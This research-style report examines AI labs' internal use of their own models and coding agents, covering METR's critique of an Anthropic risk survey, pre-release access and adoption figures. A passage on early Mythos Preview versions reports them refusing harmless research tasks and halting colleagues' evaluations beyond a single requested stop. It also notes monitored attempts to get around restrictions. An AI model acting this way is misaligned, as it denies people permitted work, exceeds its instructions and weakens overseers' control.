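Labs don't always gain from making AI look powerful. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its model Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees about whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of them thought it could.

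METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the survey for its small sample of sixteen people and for its answer options. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who saw a 1% chance and someone who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box. The survey also told staff that Anthropic would use it to rule a higher risk level in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might lead people to understate what the model could do.

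At first, five of the 16 gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk. One of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no, as METR pointed out in its original review. METR saw no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had only summaries of the conversations.

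METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on outside evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of public use, that the model had automated a field of research. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but let METR publish it without redactions.

### Reasons to take the figures seriously

The labs also publish facts that make their products look worse. Anthropic calls its eightfold rise in code "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. It reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and that in late 2025 many staff thought Claude's code was worse than their own. In one test, a Claude judge compared Claude's suggestions with decisions Anthropic's researchers had made. The judge preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time when the researcher had taken a wrong turn, but Anthropic also reported that the models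 won only about 20% of the time when the researcher had chosen well.

Such admissions help readers judge how much to discount the headline figures, but they don't prove the figures are right, since a company can be candid about details and still choose which results to publish. Readers get no such help with Google's claim that agents and engineers completed one complex code migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. It is a single, hand-picked case, and Semafor considered the time claims close to impossible to check.

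### Better measurements

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 ways to track how far AI is automating AI research and what effects this has. Several would address gaps in the published figures.

| Measurement | What it would help show | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers divide their time, recorded by software | whether AI frees time or moves it into checking | staff privacy |
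| How a lab divides its compute between activities | how much goes to running models for its own research | the lab must classify every use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | whether machines are replacing labour | chip prices also affect it |
| Faults in AI-produced work, by level of human review | whether extra output brings extra errors | the lab must label and trace the work |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance | whether research is getting faster | people and AI both contribute |

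Time and compute records would be the most informative measures of adoption because they cover work that the share of code written by AI leaves out, such as planning experiments and reading results. They would also be harder to inflate by changing what counts as "AI-written". The compute needed for a fixed level of performance is the closest measure of research acceleration, but a lab would have to compare it with the other records to tell whether AI was the cause. Chan and colleagues stress that no single measure is enough, and suggest that companies could report the sensitive ones confidentially to governments, perhaps as industry-wide totals.

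METR is considering trials in which every developer gets the same fixed tasks, so that nobody can hold back the ones that suit AI best. For surveys, it recommends that labs ask managers or productivity researchers how much more valuable their colleagues' work has become, instead of asking individuals how much faster they feel. It also wants to run a survey like its own inside the major AI companies. If lab staff and outside workers answered the same questions, researchers could compare the two groups directly, which they can't do with the figures from Google, Anthropic and Sonar.

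## How much of a head start does use before release give?

Anthropic's staff started using Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it on 7 April. Customers trail OpenAI's staff by 6 to 11 months, so early access alone probably explains only a small part of that lag. But early access matters more when new models come often, and Anthropic can now upgrade a model within two months. Labs also keep some strong models for themselves.

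### What happens before release

A lab first trains a model on a huge body of text (pretraining), then trains it further to behave as a useful assistant (post-training). During training, it saves copies of the model, called snapshots. Staff can use a snapshot while training continues, so their head start can begin before the model is finished.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which covers the model's abilities and safety tests, describes most of the stages below. These stages overlapped, since outsiders were testing the model while staff were already using it.

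| Stage | What happened | Who could use the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | researchers reviewed its behaviour on training tasks | the teams training and testing it |
| 24-hour review | Anthropic ran about a dozen quick safety checks | a small test group |
| Internal use, from 24 February | staff used it for real work while training continued | staff generally, including through Claude Code |
| Outside testing | evaluators and pilot users tried early versions | selected outsiders |
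| Announcement, 7 April | Anthropic published the test results | partners working on cyber defence |

The 24-hour review was new, and it shortens a six-week lead only slightly. Previously, staff could use a snapshot as soon as it did well enough in Anthropic's tests during training. Mythos Preview looked so capable that the company first wanted some assurance that it wouldn't damage internal systems. One check replayed a week of employees' real requests to coding agents. A year earlier, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had called for tests before widespread internal use, because many labs' safety policies focused on tests before public release.

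Some outsiders also had early access. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version in March and estimated that it could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, with a success rate of about half. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic's launch partners also had the model well before 7 April. Anthropic's staff therefore had a lead of less than six weeks over those partners.

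### Models that stay inside for longer

Most ordinary firms were still waiting for Mythos Preview after 7 April. Anthropic decided against a general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model only to organisations that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity, so a bank could not buy it to help rewrite its billing system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, dated 28 May, says that Opus 4.8 did not surpass the company's most capable model. A firm using the newest Opus model therefore still did not have Anthropic's most capable one 93 days after staff got Mythos Preview.

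Exact dates for other models are scarce. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier labs use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) puts the usual wait at months. Its main example is an OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level in the world's most prestigious mathematics competition but was not going to be released for months. This shows that OpenAI held back a strong model, but not that its staff adopted it, since a model that excels at competition problems may be little help with everyday engineering.

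Anthropic's "Model 2" is better evidence of adoption. The company disclosed in August 2026 that staff used the model heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and that it had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release. The disclosure covered events up to 15 July, so staff had probably had Model 2 for at least a month by the time Anthropic disclosed it, and their head start had no planned end.

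Model 2's lead varied by test. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, it led by only 1.5 points, which the AI blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, equates to about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the later Mythos 5. Thezvi guesses that Anthropic left out some general skills because it wanted the model for internal work. If so, general benchmarks understate how useful such a model is to the lab.

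Safety concerns can also delay a release. Axios reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra in August because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies feared some models were too unsafe to release at all. If a lab withholds a model for this reason but keeps using it, the lab's head start grows.

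### Why six weeks counts for more when models change quickly

One way to judge a head start is to compare it with the time a model stays current:

ratio = lead time ÷ time between model generations

A ratio of 0.5 means staff have a newer model than customers half the time. If the ratio is above 1, staff are always at least one model ahead.

A model generation can be short. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, an upgrade to Opus 4.8, is dated 24 July, 57 days after the one for Opus 4.8. The table applies the six-week lead to generations of different lengths. The last column adds a hypothetical four weeks for a firm to switch to each new model after release.

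| Time between generations | Ratio, if the firm switches on release day | Ratio, if the firm takes 4 weeks to switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 6 months | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 57 days | 0.74 | 1.23 |

With one new model a year, staff would have a newer model than customers for six weeks and the same model for the other 46. With a new model every 57 days, they would have a newer one for 42 of every 57 days. The slower firm takes four weeks to switch after a release, which is quick for a large company, but at this pace it would never have the same model as the lab. It would switch to each model 70 days after staff first got it, and by then staff would have been using the next one for 13 days.

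These ratios combine the lead on one model with the interval between two others, but the dates for Mythos Preview give a similar result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, its previous frontier model, was out by 6 February, 60 days before the Mythos Preview announcement. Staff got the early version of Mythos Preview 18 days after 6 February, so their lead was 42 days and the ratio is 0.7. A firm that adopted Opus 4.6 as soon as it came out therefore had the same best model as Anthropic's staff for about three weeks at most.

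A new model is also not always a large improvement on the last one. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. At that rate, it rises about 1.6 points in six weeks. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year, or about 0.7 points in six weeks. OpenAI's o3 scored 4.4 points more than o1, which came out four months earlier.

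Those are averages, and Mythos Preview was an unusually large upgrade. Thezvi considers the jump from Opus 4.6 worth several ordinary releases, so Anthropic's staff were much further ahead during those six weeks than a six-week lead would normally put them.

Amodei has proposed making labs wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before they use a new model to help build its successor. At one upgrade every 57 days, that is between 1.1 and 1.6 generations. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, wants labs to make the model public for at least 90 days first. Customers, who usually get a model after the lab does, would then have it before the lab could use it to help build the next one.

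### How much of the customers' lag could early access explain?

Six weeks is about 13% of an 11-month lag and 23% of a 6-month one. Users of the Opus models waited at least 93 days, and 93 days is about 28% of the 11-month lag and 51% of the 6-month one. These shares combine Anthropic's release dates with OpenAI's customer lag, so they are only a rough guide.

Early access probably matters less than it seems. Most of the customers in Johnston and colleagues' comparison already had Codex available but weren't using it, or were using it for much less of their work than OpenAI's staff were. The staff may have had better models inside Codex at times, but that would not explain why so few customers had opened it at all.

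Short head starts don't add up over time. If staff get ten models in a row six weeks early, they are still six weeks ahead after the tenth. The gap would grow to most of a year only if labs held models back for longer or customers were slow to adopt them after release.

### What staff gain besides time

Early users learn what they can safely delegate to a model. Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview reliable enough to give it wider permissions than earlier models and to check on it less often. Customers have to learn this themselves after release, although labs share some of what they learn. For instance, Anthropic urged its outside partners not to use Mythos Preview where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

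Staff can also report problems while there is still time to fix the model. Early versions of Mythos Preview wrote technical text so full of jargon that even experts could struggle with it. These versions also sometimes refused harmless research tasks or referred to requests that nobody had made. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it stopped all the similar evaluations colleagues were running. Anthropic changed the training several times in response to such reckless behaviour, and most of these problems had become much rarer by the final version.

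A customer who reports a fault after release is more likely to improve the next model than the one they are using. Outside pilot users can report faults earlier, but there are few of them. A finished model may suit a lab's work better than an insurer's because far more of the early complaints came from people who train and test AI. Nobody has measured how large this effect is.

Labs can use versions of their models that they don't sell. Besides Model 2, AI Frontiers mentions "Gemini for Google", an internal coding assistant Google trained on its own data. Anthropic also has versions of its models without safeguards, which it uses in some safety tests. Lab staff may also get more computing power, since customers usually have a budget or a usage cap and OpenAI's employees do not. But labs publish too little about computing power per employee to show how much this contributes to their lead.

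### Why unreleased models may help less than they seem to

An unfinished model can be unpleasant to work with, as the early complaints about Mythos Preview show. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. But its automated monitoring found attempts to get around restrictions in only fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. Anthropic reports that the model was broadly popular with staff because it completed harder tasks more reliably than Opus 4.6. This is the company's account of its own product, but it fits with how widely staff used the model. Mythos Preview was an exceptionally large improvement, which gave people a good reason to put up with its faults. With a smaller upgrade, an engineer might reasonably keep using the previous model until the new one was finished.

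The strongest model could also be too expensive to run widely. Anthropic's heavy use of Model 2 suggests that cost did not prevent wide use there, although the company has not said what the model costs to run. A lab also has far fewer employees than customers. Suppose it has 5,000 employees and 5 million customers, and each employee uses 20 times as much AI as a customer. The staff need as much computing as 100,000 customers, or 2% of what all the customers use. If the unreleased model costs five times as much per token, this rises to 10%, which a lab might accept. But if agents also raise each employee's use to 200 times a customer's, the staff need as much computing as all the customers combined. High running costs are therefore more likely to keep a model off the market than to keep staff from using it, unless staff run agents on a very large scale.

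Even an affordable model needs chips that the lab could use to train its next model or serve paying customers. There is little direct evidence of how often this limits internal use. The breakdown of computing that Chan and colleagues propose would help, but some internal use also supports training. For example, Anthropic's staff use Model 2 partly to generate data of a kind that can be used to train later models. Competition for chips is a more serious limit on everyday work such as coding and drafting, because an engineer gains little from early access if their requests have to wait behind a training run.

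## What do labs gain by building tools for their own engineers?

Engineers can hand little work to a model until a tool connects it to their code. Labs build such tools for their own staff but usually start selling them within months, so having them first gives only a short lead. The longer-lasting gains come from connecting the tool to the company's own systems and from being able to change the tool, or even the model, when it fails. For example, when Google trained a version of Gemini on its own engineering records, the share of accepted code that survived into engineers' finished changes rose by about 17%. This gain is useful but far too small to explain why nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex when fewer than a fifth of OpenAI's organisational users did.

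### How the tools spread inside the labs

Claude Code began as a side project. Boris Cherny, an engineer at Anthropic, wrote the first version in about September 2024, as a command-line program that let Claude help write and change code. He shared it with his team the next day and soon found colleagues using it for their daily work, according to *I have not written a single line of code since November* (2026), Station F's account of a talk he gave. Anthropic opened it to its engineers in November 2024. *How Claude Code is built* (2025) reports that about 20% of them used it on the first day and 50% by the fifth. That is fast even for engineers, who are the people most likely to try a coding tool.

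Amodei noticed how many people were using Claude Code and asked Cherny whether he was forcing them, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). Staff also debated whether to sell the tool. Foxxe Labs quotes Cherny as recalling, "We thought it could be our secret sauce." Anthropic released it in February 2025, three months after its own engineers got it. By January 2026, Uber, Netflix and Spotify were using it, Cherny told Fortune (2026).

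In June 2026 Anthropic launched a successor for teams, Claude Tag, which works inside Slack, a workplace chat service. Anyone in a channel can type "@Claude" and a request, and the agent does the task and replies in the same thread. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) reports that the internal version was already creating 65% of the product team's code on the day customers got the beta. Customers started without the habits that Anthropic's staff had developed while using the tool.

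In May 2025, a month after first releasing Codex, OpenAI added a version that runs on the company's servers. By December, the product's lead, Alexander Embiricos, thought Codex was writing "the vast majority of Codex", according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI built an AI coding agent and uses it to improve* (2025). A desktop app followed in February 2026. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the company's "most loved internal product", according to Gergely Orosz's *How Codex is built* (2026).

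Use of Codex inside OpenAI grew most after customers could already buy it, so exclusive access cannot explain that growth. OpenAI reports that the median active user's output tokens rose 27-fold in engineering and 56-fold in research from November 2025 to June 2026. Legal, finance and recruiting switched to Codex later, around April 2026, and some departments made the switch within two or three weeks. Better models and the work teams did to fit Codex to their jobs probably each explain some of the growth.

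Google has been adapting models to its own code for longer. By February 2024 it had an internal model called Goose, trained on 25 years of the company's engineering, according to Benzinga's *Google Quietly Integrates AI Model 'Goose' To Enhance Code Writing Efficiency*. Its staff now have an internal coding tool called Jetski and their own versions of Antigravity, the agent platform Google launched publicly in November 2025 (Google, 2025). The engineer Steve Yegge had heard from a friend at Google that only about 20% of its engineers were heavy users of agents, much like the rest of the industry. Addy Osmani of Google replied in April 2026 that more than 40,000 of its software engineers used agents for coding every week (quoted in Willison, 2026). Both could be right, since Osmani's total includes anyone who runs an agent just once a week.

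### From a complaint to a better tool

Suppose a researcher asks an agent to start a training run, and the agent sends the job to the wrong computing cluster (a large group of linked machines). She reports the problem that morning. A colleague who builds the tool finds in the session record that the agent read an outdated list of clusters, and corrects the list. The tool works for everyone by the afternoon. If an insurer's agent makes a similar mistake, the vendor may be unable to see the insurer's systems, and the insurer may be unable to change the agent.

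That example is invented, but labs do have frequent internal feedback and tools for tracing failures. Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, said that the team received a message in its internal feedback channel every five minutes, according to the newsletter Every. *How Google DeepMind Runs Agents at Scale* (Sawhney and Ballantyne, 2026) describes internal tools that let Google's engineers trace a failure in detail. One follows a user's request down to the raw text that reached the model. Another stores every step of a coding session, so that an engineer can find where the agent started going in circles.

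Heavy internal use also produces data for changing the model itself, though this takes much longer than changing the tool. *Customizing an LLM for Enterprise Software Engineering* (Kini, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google built its internal model, Gemini for Google. Google gathered about a trillion tokens of code, code reviews, internal documents, bug fixes and records of how engineers used their tools.

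Some of the best training examples came from engineers' ordinary work. Google's code editor saves a series of snapshots as an engineer types. If a program fails to build at one snapshot but builds at a later one, the edits in between show how to fix the error. Google could extract millions of such examples without paying anyone to label them. Later in training, it used records of which AI suggestions engineers had accepted, rejected or rewritten.

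In September 2025 Google tested Gemini for Google against the standard Gemini on 29,000 of its developers. It randomly assigned each developer one of the two, without telling them which, and analysed seven working days of use.

| Measure | Change with Gemini for Google |
|---|---|
| Rounds of work needed per request | 23% fewer |
| Time per request | 9% less |
| Share of suggested lines that developers accepted | 4.5% higher |
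| Share of accepted code that survived into the finished change | 17% higher |
| Code changes submitted with the agent's help | 11% to 14% more |

The share of suggested code that survives is the acceptance rate multiplied by the survival rate of accepted code. If standard Gemini suggested 1,000 lines, of which developers accepted 600 and 300 survived, then for 1,000 lines from the custom model, developers would accept about 627 and about 366 would survive. That is 22% more surviving code.

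This is much stronger evidence than staff estimates, because Google assigned the models at random and recorded what happened to the code. But some developers assigned standard Gemini complained that quality had dropped and looked for ways around the experiment to get the custom model back. They had evidently used it before and may have learned to write requests that suited it, which would exaggerate its advantage. Kini and colleagues did not compare the custom model with retrieval, a cheaper method in which software looks up relevant internal documents and adds them to each request. A customer with good retrieval might get part of the same gain.

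Both groups in the experiment used the same in-house tools, so the result measures only the effect of training the model on Google's data. Connecting the tool to Google's systems would add a further benefit, but the experiment cannot show how large it is.

Most other organisations would find it hard to copy Kini and colleagues' method, although the researchers present it as one that others can copy. When Google simply continued training the finished Gemini on internal data, the model lost much of what it had learned, and its score on competitive programming problems fell from 16.6% to 1.3%. The score recovered to 12.0% when Google instead started from an earlier, unfinished copy of the model and mixed in some of Gemini's original training data. Firms that buy access to a closed model do not normally get an unfinished copy or the original training data.

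Ordinary firms also have less data. Spotify has about 20 million lines of code, according to Anthropic's *Q&A* with the company's chief architect. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is 200 million tokens, one five-thousandth of Google's trillion-token collection. The comparison is loose because Google also counted reviews, logs and old versions of its code, but few firms could come close to a trillion tokens.

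Google cannot sell a model like this because it contains trade secrets, but it can still learn from building one. heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models* describes such internal models as a possible step towards better public ones. Cherny says Anthropic's products provide signals for improving its models. Neither company has published how much internal use improves the models it sells. Paying customers also provide feedback, but the lab decides which complaints to act on first.

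### Turning one person's method into everyone's

Someone who finds a good way to use an agent can save it as a reusable instruction called a skill. Almost every Codex user at OpenAI relies on skills. A skill can be very simple. According to InfoQ (2026), Cherny uses a saved command dozens of times a day to record a code change, upload it and request a review. The command first collects the status of his files, which saves a few exchanges with the model each time.

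Longer skills hold knowledge that a new colleague would otherwise have to ask for. In a recorded event OpenAI (2026) published in July, data scientist Melanie Appleby showed how her team prepares its weekly business metrics report. A reliable report can take a data scientist one or two days, even with some help from AI. Her team wrote a skill that lists which metrics matter, how the company defines them, which datasets to trust and how to lay out the report. She also connected Codex to the company's data warehouse, its system for product experiments, its shared files and Slack.

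Appleby can now ask Codex for "this week's KPI update" (key performance indicators) in one sentence. Codex queries the data, compares them with the previous week's, looks for experiments that might explain any change and drafts the report. In her demonstration, the draft showed a fall in European revenue, and she told Codex to investigate. A scheduled job produces a new draft every Thursday morning, and she checks it against what the team already knows. At the same event, Ken Claassen, who leads part of OpenAI's sales organisation, said that his team updates a skill whenever it leads to an error. One of his skills is 2,400 words long.

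Newcomers benefit immediately from skills and connections others have set up. Drew Johnston, the lead researcher on OpenAI's study of Codex, wrote and tested all his code by hand in his previous job. He said his daily work changed "pretty much overnight" when he joined OpenAI in January 2026. Mike Krieger of Anthropic says in Fast Company's *Anthropic’s office is surprisingly AI-first, even for an AI company* that if someone in finance works out how to review contracts with Claude, the next person gets the same quality on the first day. Anthropic keeps a record of each version of a skill, as programmers do with code.

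A company can also accumulate too many skills. Sawhney describes "skill sprawl" at Google, where experts contribute instructions faster than anyone can test them. Testing a skill properly requires realistic problems and an isolated copy of the right systems, and Google leaves much of that work to whoever wrote the skill.

Any firm can write skills, but few have. OpenAI reports that 19% of its weekly users at the heaviest-using tenth of firms use skills, compared with 3% at typical firms. Some useful skills are free. Mark Pike, a lawyer at Anthropic, built a tool in one afternoon that checks draft documents for legal risks, and he has put its instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub. But Appleby's skill would be useless at an insurer, which has different metrics and data. The labs' advantage here comes mostly from having already written down how they do their own work.

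### A researcher's hour with Codex

OpenAI's *From hypothesis to dashboard in an hour* (2026) describes how Aidan McLaughlin, a researcher who works on the company's main models, used Codex to study a large training dataset. He suspected that the data contained a certain pattern. Separate database queries would have made it hard to see the data as a whole. A website would show it better, but he had little experience building them.

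He asked Codex to build a page that displayed the data from end to end. About an hour later, he had one that summarised each class of data and let him open individual records with their context alongside. Codex wrote the code for the page, while he still used his usual programming languages for the analysis. The pattern was now obvious, so his team moved from asking whether it existed to asking how to train on it, which led to new training techniques.

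OpenAI says the work would normally have taken weeks, but nobody ran a comparison to check. The company has also kept the pattern secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new techniques improved a model. Unlike the barely needed dashboard in METR's example, this one still seems to have been worth building, because it changed what the team did next.

Any Codex customer could do most of what McLaughlin did. An analyst at an insurer could ask for a similar page about claims, and Codex would probably build it just as quickly. But Codex would first need permission to read the claims and a working connection to the system that holds them, whereas McLaughlin already had both for the training data.

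### Connecting a tool that somebody else built

A customer can set up Claude Tag in four steps: link it to Slack, connect it to the firm's tools, set a monthly spending limit and test it in a private channel. The second step can take months of work. An administrator may be able to connect an insurer's modern claims database in a morning, but if the claims are in a twenty-year-old program that no other software can query, somebody has to build the connection first.

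Anthropic also had an easier start because its staff already did much of their daily work in Slack and were in the habit of using channels that all colleagues can read. Willison noted after a conversation with Anthropic employees in July 2026 that they consider this habit key to the company's success. Claude Tag learns from the channels it can see, so it would have much less to learn from at a firm whose staff mostly use email and private messages.

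Firms rarely publish how much time or money they spend on these connections. Most available figures describe results and come through the vendors. Wiz, a cloud security company, used Claude Code to convert 50,000 lines of code in about 20 hours, according to Fast Company. Its engineers had estimated two to three months. At Spotify, AI now writes 73% of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review. Both are software companies that bought the same tool as everyone else, so a firm doesn't need to build its own agent to use one heavily. But their experience is a poor guide for companies with scattered records, like those in *Agentic AI in Industry*.

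Larger firms also benefit more, because a connection takes about the same work to build however many people use it. Suppose a firm has 12 systems to connect and each takes one engineer six weeks. The total is 72 weeks, or 2,880 hours, which is about one hour per engineer at a firm with 3,000 engineers and about 29 hours per engineer at a firm with 100. A large bank would get the same saving as a large lab, so this part of the advantage has little to do with training models.

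### When an in-house tool holds staff back

Google is the clearest example of the drawbacks of building tools in-house. According to The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026), Google had half a dozen differently named coding products in April 2026, and several parts of the company were developing AI coding tools separately. Kathy Korevec, who had overseen one of the products, described "smart teams solving similar problems in slightly different ways". She had just left for OpenAI, a competitor, but her account is consistent with Google's own effort to bring its internal tools together under Antigravity. Antigravity came out of a $2.4 billion deal for the staff and technology of the start-up Windsurf. Gergely Orosz, in *Antigravity 2.0 takes ‘IDE’ out of its new IDE* (2026), thought its second version resembled a clone of OpenAI's Codex app.

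Some Google engineers preferred Claude Code, and a few teams at Google DeepMind, including people working on Gemini, had access to it. Most employees could not use it without an exception. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, required every Gemini engineer to use internal agents for complex tasks, The Decoder reports. Such a rule increases the use of in-house tools whether or not they are the best available. It also brings in more feedback, which should help the tools improve. Whether the requirement is worthwhile depends on how far the tools are behind competing ones and how quickly they catch up.

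A lab's staff may also lack the computing power to run the tools it builds. Google, unlike OpenAI, limits how much AI its staff can use. Ballantyne said internal users of Antigravity have tighter limits than customers because customers get priority. Sawhney said some heavy users at DeepMind eventually run out of quota and have to stop.

In-house tools also age quickly. Varun Mohan, who helps lead Antigravity, calls anything built around a model "a massively depreciating asset" in Kleiner Perkins' *Google DeepMind’s Vision for Agent-First Development* (2026), because the next model may be able to do the same thing without it. Willison reports that Anthropic recently cut 80% of the standing instructions that Claude Code gives its model, since newer models often work better with fewer rules. Engineers had spent time writing and testing the deleted text. A firm that buys its agent leaves this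 upkeep to the vendor.

Agents are making such tools quicker to build, for both labs and ordinary firms. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months on a software product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote the product, its tests and the team's internal tools, in what the team estimates was a tenth of the time the work would usually have taken. The team based this estimate on its own judgment, without a measured comparison.

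Even a well-connected agent has to wait for the systems around it. A Google employee told 404 Media that AI had shifted the bottleneck from writing code to testing, build times and human review. When Google used its custom model to update 5,359 old test files in three months, Kini and colleagues found that engineers accepted about 87% of the AI's code unchanged, and that the main delay was their review. Google has since trained models to check code against its style rules for each programming language, and teams add instructions for their own products. *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon* (Weale, Yang and Biernat, 2026) describes an overnight run in October 2026 in which an agent looked for ways to speed up a 205,000-line program at Google. Engineers still reviewed the results themselves, releasing two of the agent's improvements and rejecting four.

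## What do skilled staff, large budgets and the absence of procurement add?

OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters could use Codex free and without waiting for procurement, but they hardly used it in January 2026. About four months later, after OpenAI had improved the product and trained staff to use it, Codex produced three-quarters of their AI output. Free use and the absence of procurement are therefore not enough for fast adoption. They matter more once people want to use agents heavily, because heavy use is expensive and an ordinary firm has to approve the bill.

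### What each advantage would predict

A lab's staff are skilled, don't pay for the AI they use and can start using it without going through procurement. A lab tends to have all of these advantages at once, so it is easy to credit the wrong one, but they should lead to different patterns of adoption.

| Advantage | Pattern to expect if it were the main cause |
|---|---|
| Technical fluency | Engineers adopt first and fastest, at labs and customers alike |
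| Free use | People adopt wherever they face no charge or cap, even for jobs of little value |
| No procurement | Firms start late, but their staff catch up soon after the purchase |

OpenAI's history fits poorly with all three predictions. Codex came out in April 2025, and the staff were as skilled then as they are now. Yet OpenAI reports that through August 2025 the average employee generated less than 10% of their output tokens with Codex, and ChatGPT remained the default.

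Procurement also explains little of the gap between OpenAI and its existing customers, because those customers had already bought a business plan, though some may have needed separate approval before staff could use Codex. People with personal accounts have no purchasing department, and they used Codex even less than people at organisations did. Many of them want a chatbot for homework or recipes, so this is not a fair test of how procurement affects firms, but it does show that easy access leads to little use among people who have no work to delegate.

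Fluency could mean skill at programming or experience with AI models. Programming skill is a poor explanation for why OpenAI's engineers use Codex far more than customers' engineers, who can also program. Experience with models is more plausible. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI's workers as highly familiar with frontier models, but they did not measure this familiarity or compare it with customers'.

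### How OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters switched

OpenAI's non-technical departments are a better test because they changed quickly. The table shows Codex's share of the average employee's output tokens from Codex and ChatGPT. It combines dates from Johnston and colleagues with OpenAI's companion post.

| Date | Engineers | Legal and recruiting |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | more than half | close to zero |
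| Early April 2026 | over 90% | about 20% |
| About a month later | over 90% | about 75% |
| June 2026 | 99% | over 85% |

Technical fluency predicts who started first but not who changed fastest, since the lawyers and recruiters moved through the middle of the range more quickly than the engineers had. Starting later helped them, because the product was better by then and colleagues had already worked out how to use it.

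An agent can supply some of the technical skill that its user lacks. OpenAI found that over a quarter of the work that staff in business functions did with Codex was engineering or coding. A recruiter who can't program can ask for a script that merges two lists of candidates. She still has to notice if the script drops half the names, but that takes more knowledge of recruiting than of programming.

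Like fluency, free use and the absence of procurement cannot explain why use rose sharply in April, because neither changed between January and May, as far as the published accounts show. Johnston and colleagues write that the switch coincided with a company-wide effort to adopt Codex, including training sessions and regular feedback. During the same period, OpenAI also launched desktop apps for Mac and Windows and an update for knowledge work, meaning office tasks such as drafting documents and analysing spreadsheets. The apps might well appeal to staff, such as lawyers, who would never open a command-line tool.

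The timing therefore points more to management effort and better tools than to the three standing advantages. But a standing advantage can still be necessary. If each lawyer had needed a manager's permission to spend $50 on an experiment, the training sessions might have produced much less.

### Why the switch cannot settle the question

The training and the product improvements overlapped, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. OpenAI could have learned more by training some departments a month before others, with everyone using the same version of Codex.

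Lawyers at other organisations are a rough comparison because they could use the improved product but did not take part in OpenAI's push. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that weekly Codex users in enterprise customers' legal departments rose 108-fold between February and the summer, compared with fivefold in engineering. That growth started from almost nothing, and in June Codex produced only 1.9% of the average outside legal user's tokens, according to Johnston and colleagues, against more than 85% for the average lawyer at OpenAI.

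If better tools were the whole explanation, those two figures would be much closer. Something else about OpenAI must have mattered, but the comparison doesn't show what it was. OpenAI's lawyers had training, free use, connected systems and colleagues who build the product, and they had chosen to work at an AI company. Some outside lawyers may also use a specialist legal tool that OpenAI's records don't cover.

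The sudden rise in April is also weaker evidence for the training push than it appears, because adoption often speeds up without any push as new users show colleagues what a tool can do. In a simple model of this process, the odds of use (users divided by non-users) multiply by the same factor every month. If token shares are treated as shares of people, the rise from 20% to 75% increased the odds twelvefold in a month, from 0.25 to 3. January's share was "close to zero", which could mean 2% or 0.1%. At 2%, the odds had taken the previous three months to grow twelvefold, so something probably changed in April. At 0.1%, the odds had already been growing about sixfold a month, and April looks much less unusual.

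Token shares also exaggerate how much work moved. Suppose a task generates ten times as many tokens in Codex as in ChatGPT because the agent writes out every step. A lawyer who does 100 tasks with AI would then reach a 20% Codex token share by giving Codex two or three of them, 75% by giving it 23, and 85% by giving it 36. On these invented numbers, about two-thirds of her tasks would still go to the chatbot when Codex was already her "primary" tool.

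Besides moving old tasks to Codex, legal staff were probably also giving AI more tasks, or longer ones. In the same example, moving 36 of 100 tasks to Codex would raise the lawyer's total tokens about fourfold, but the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025.

### What the researchers' usage would cost

In OpenAI's research organisation, people who want to use agents heavily face no limit. OpenAI says that by mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Both figures value usage at API prices, the listed per-token rates that customers pay when their own software sends requests to a model. In November, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the heaviest users were using as much as $23,000 a day.

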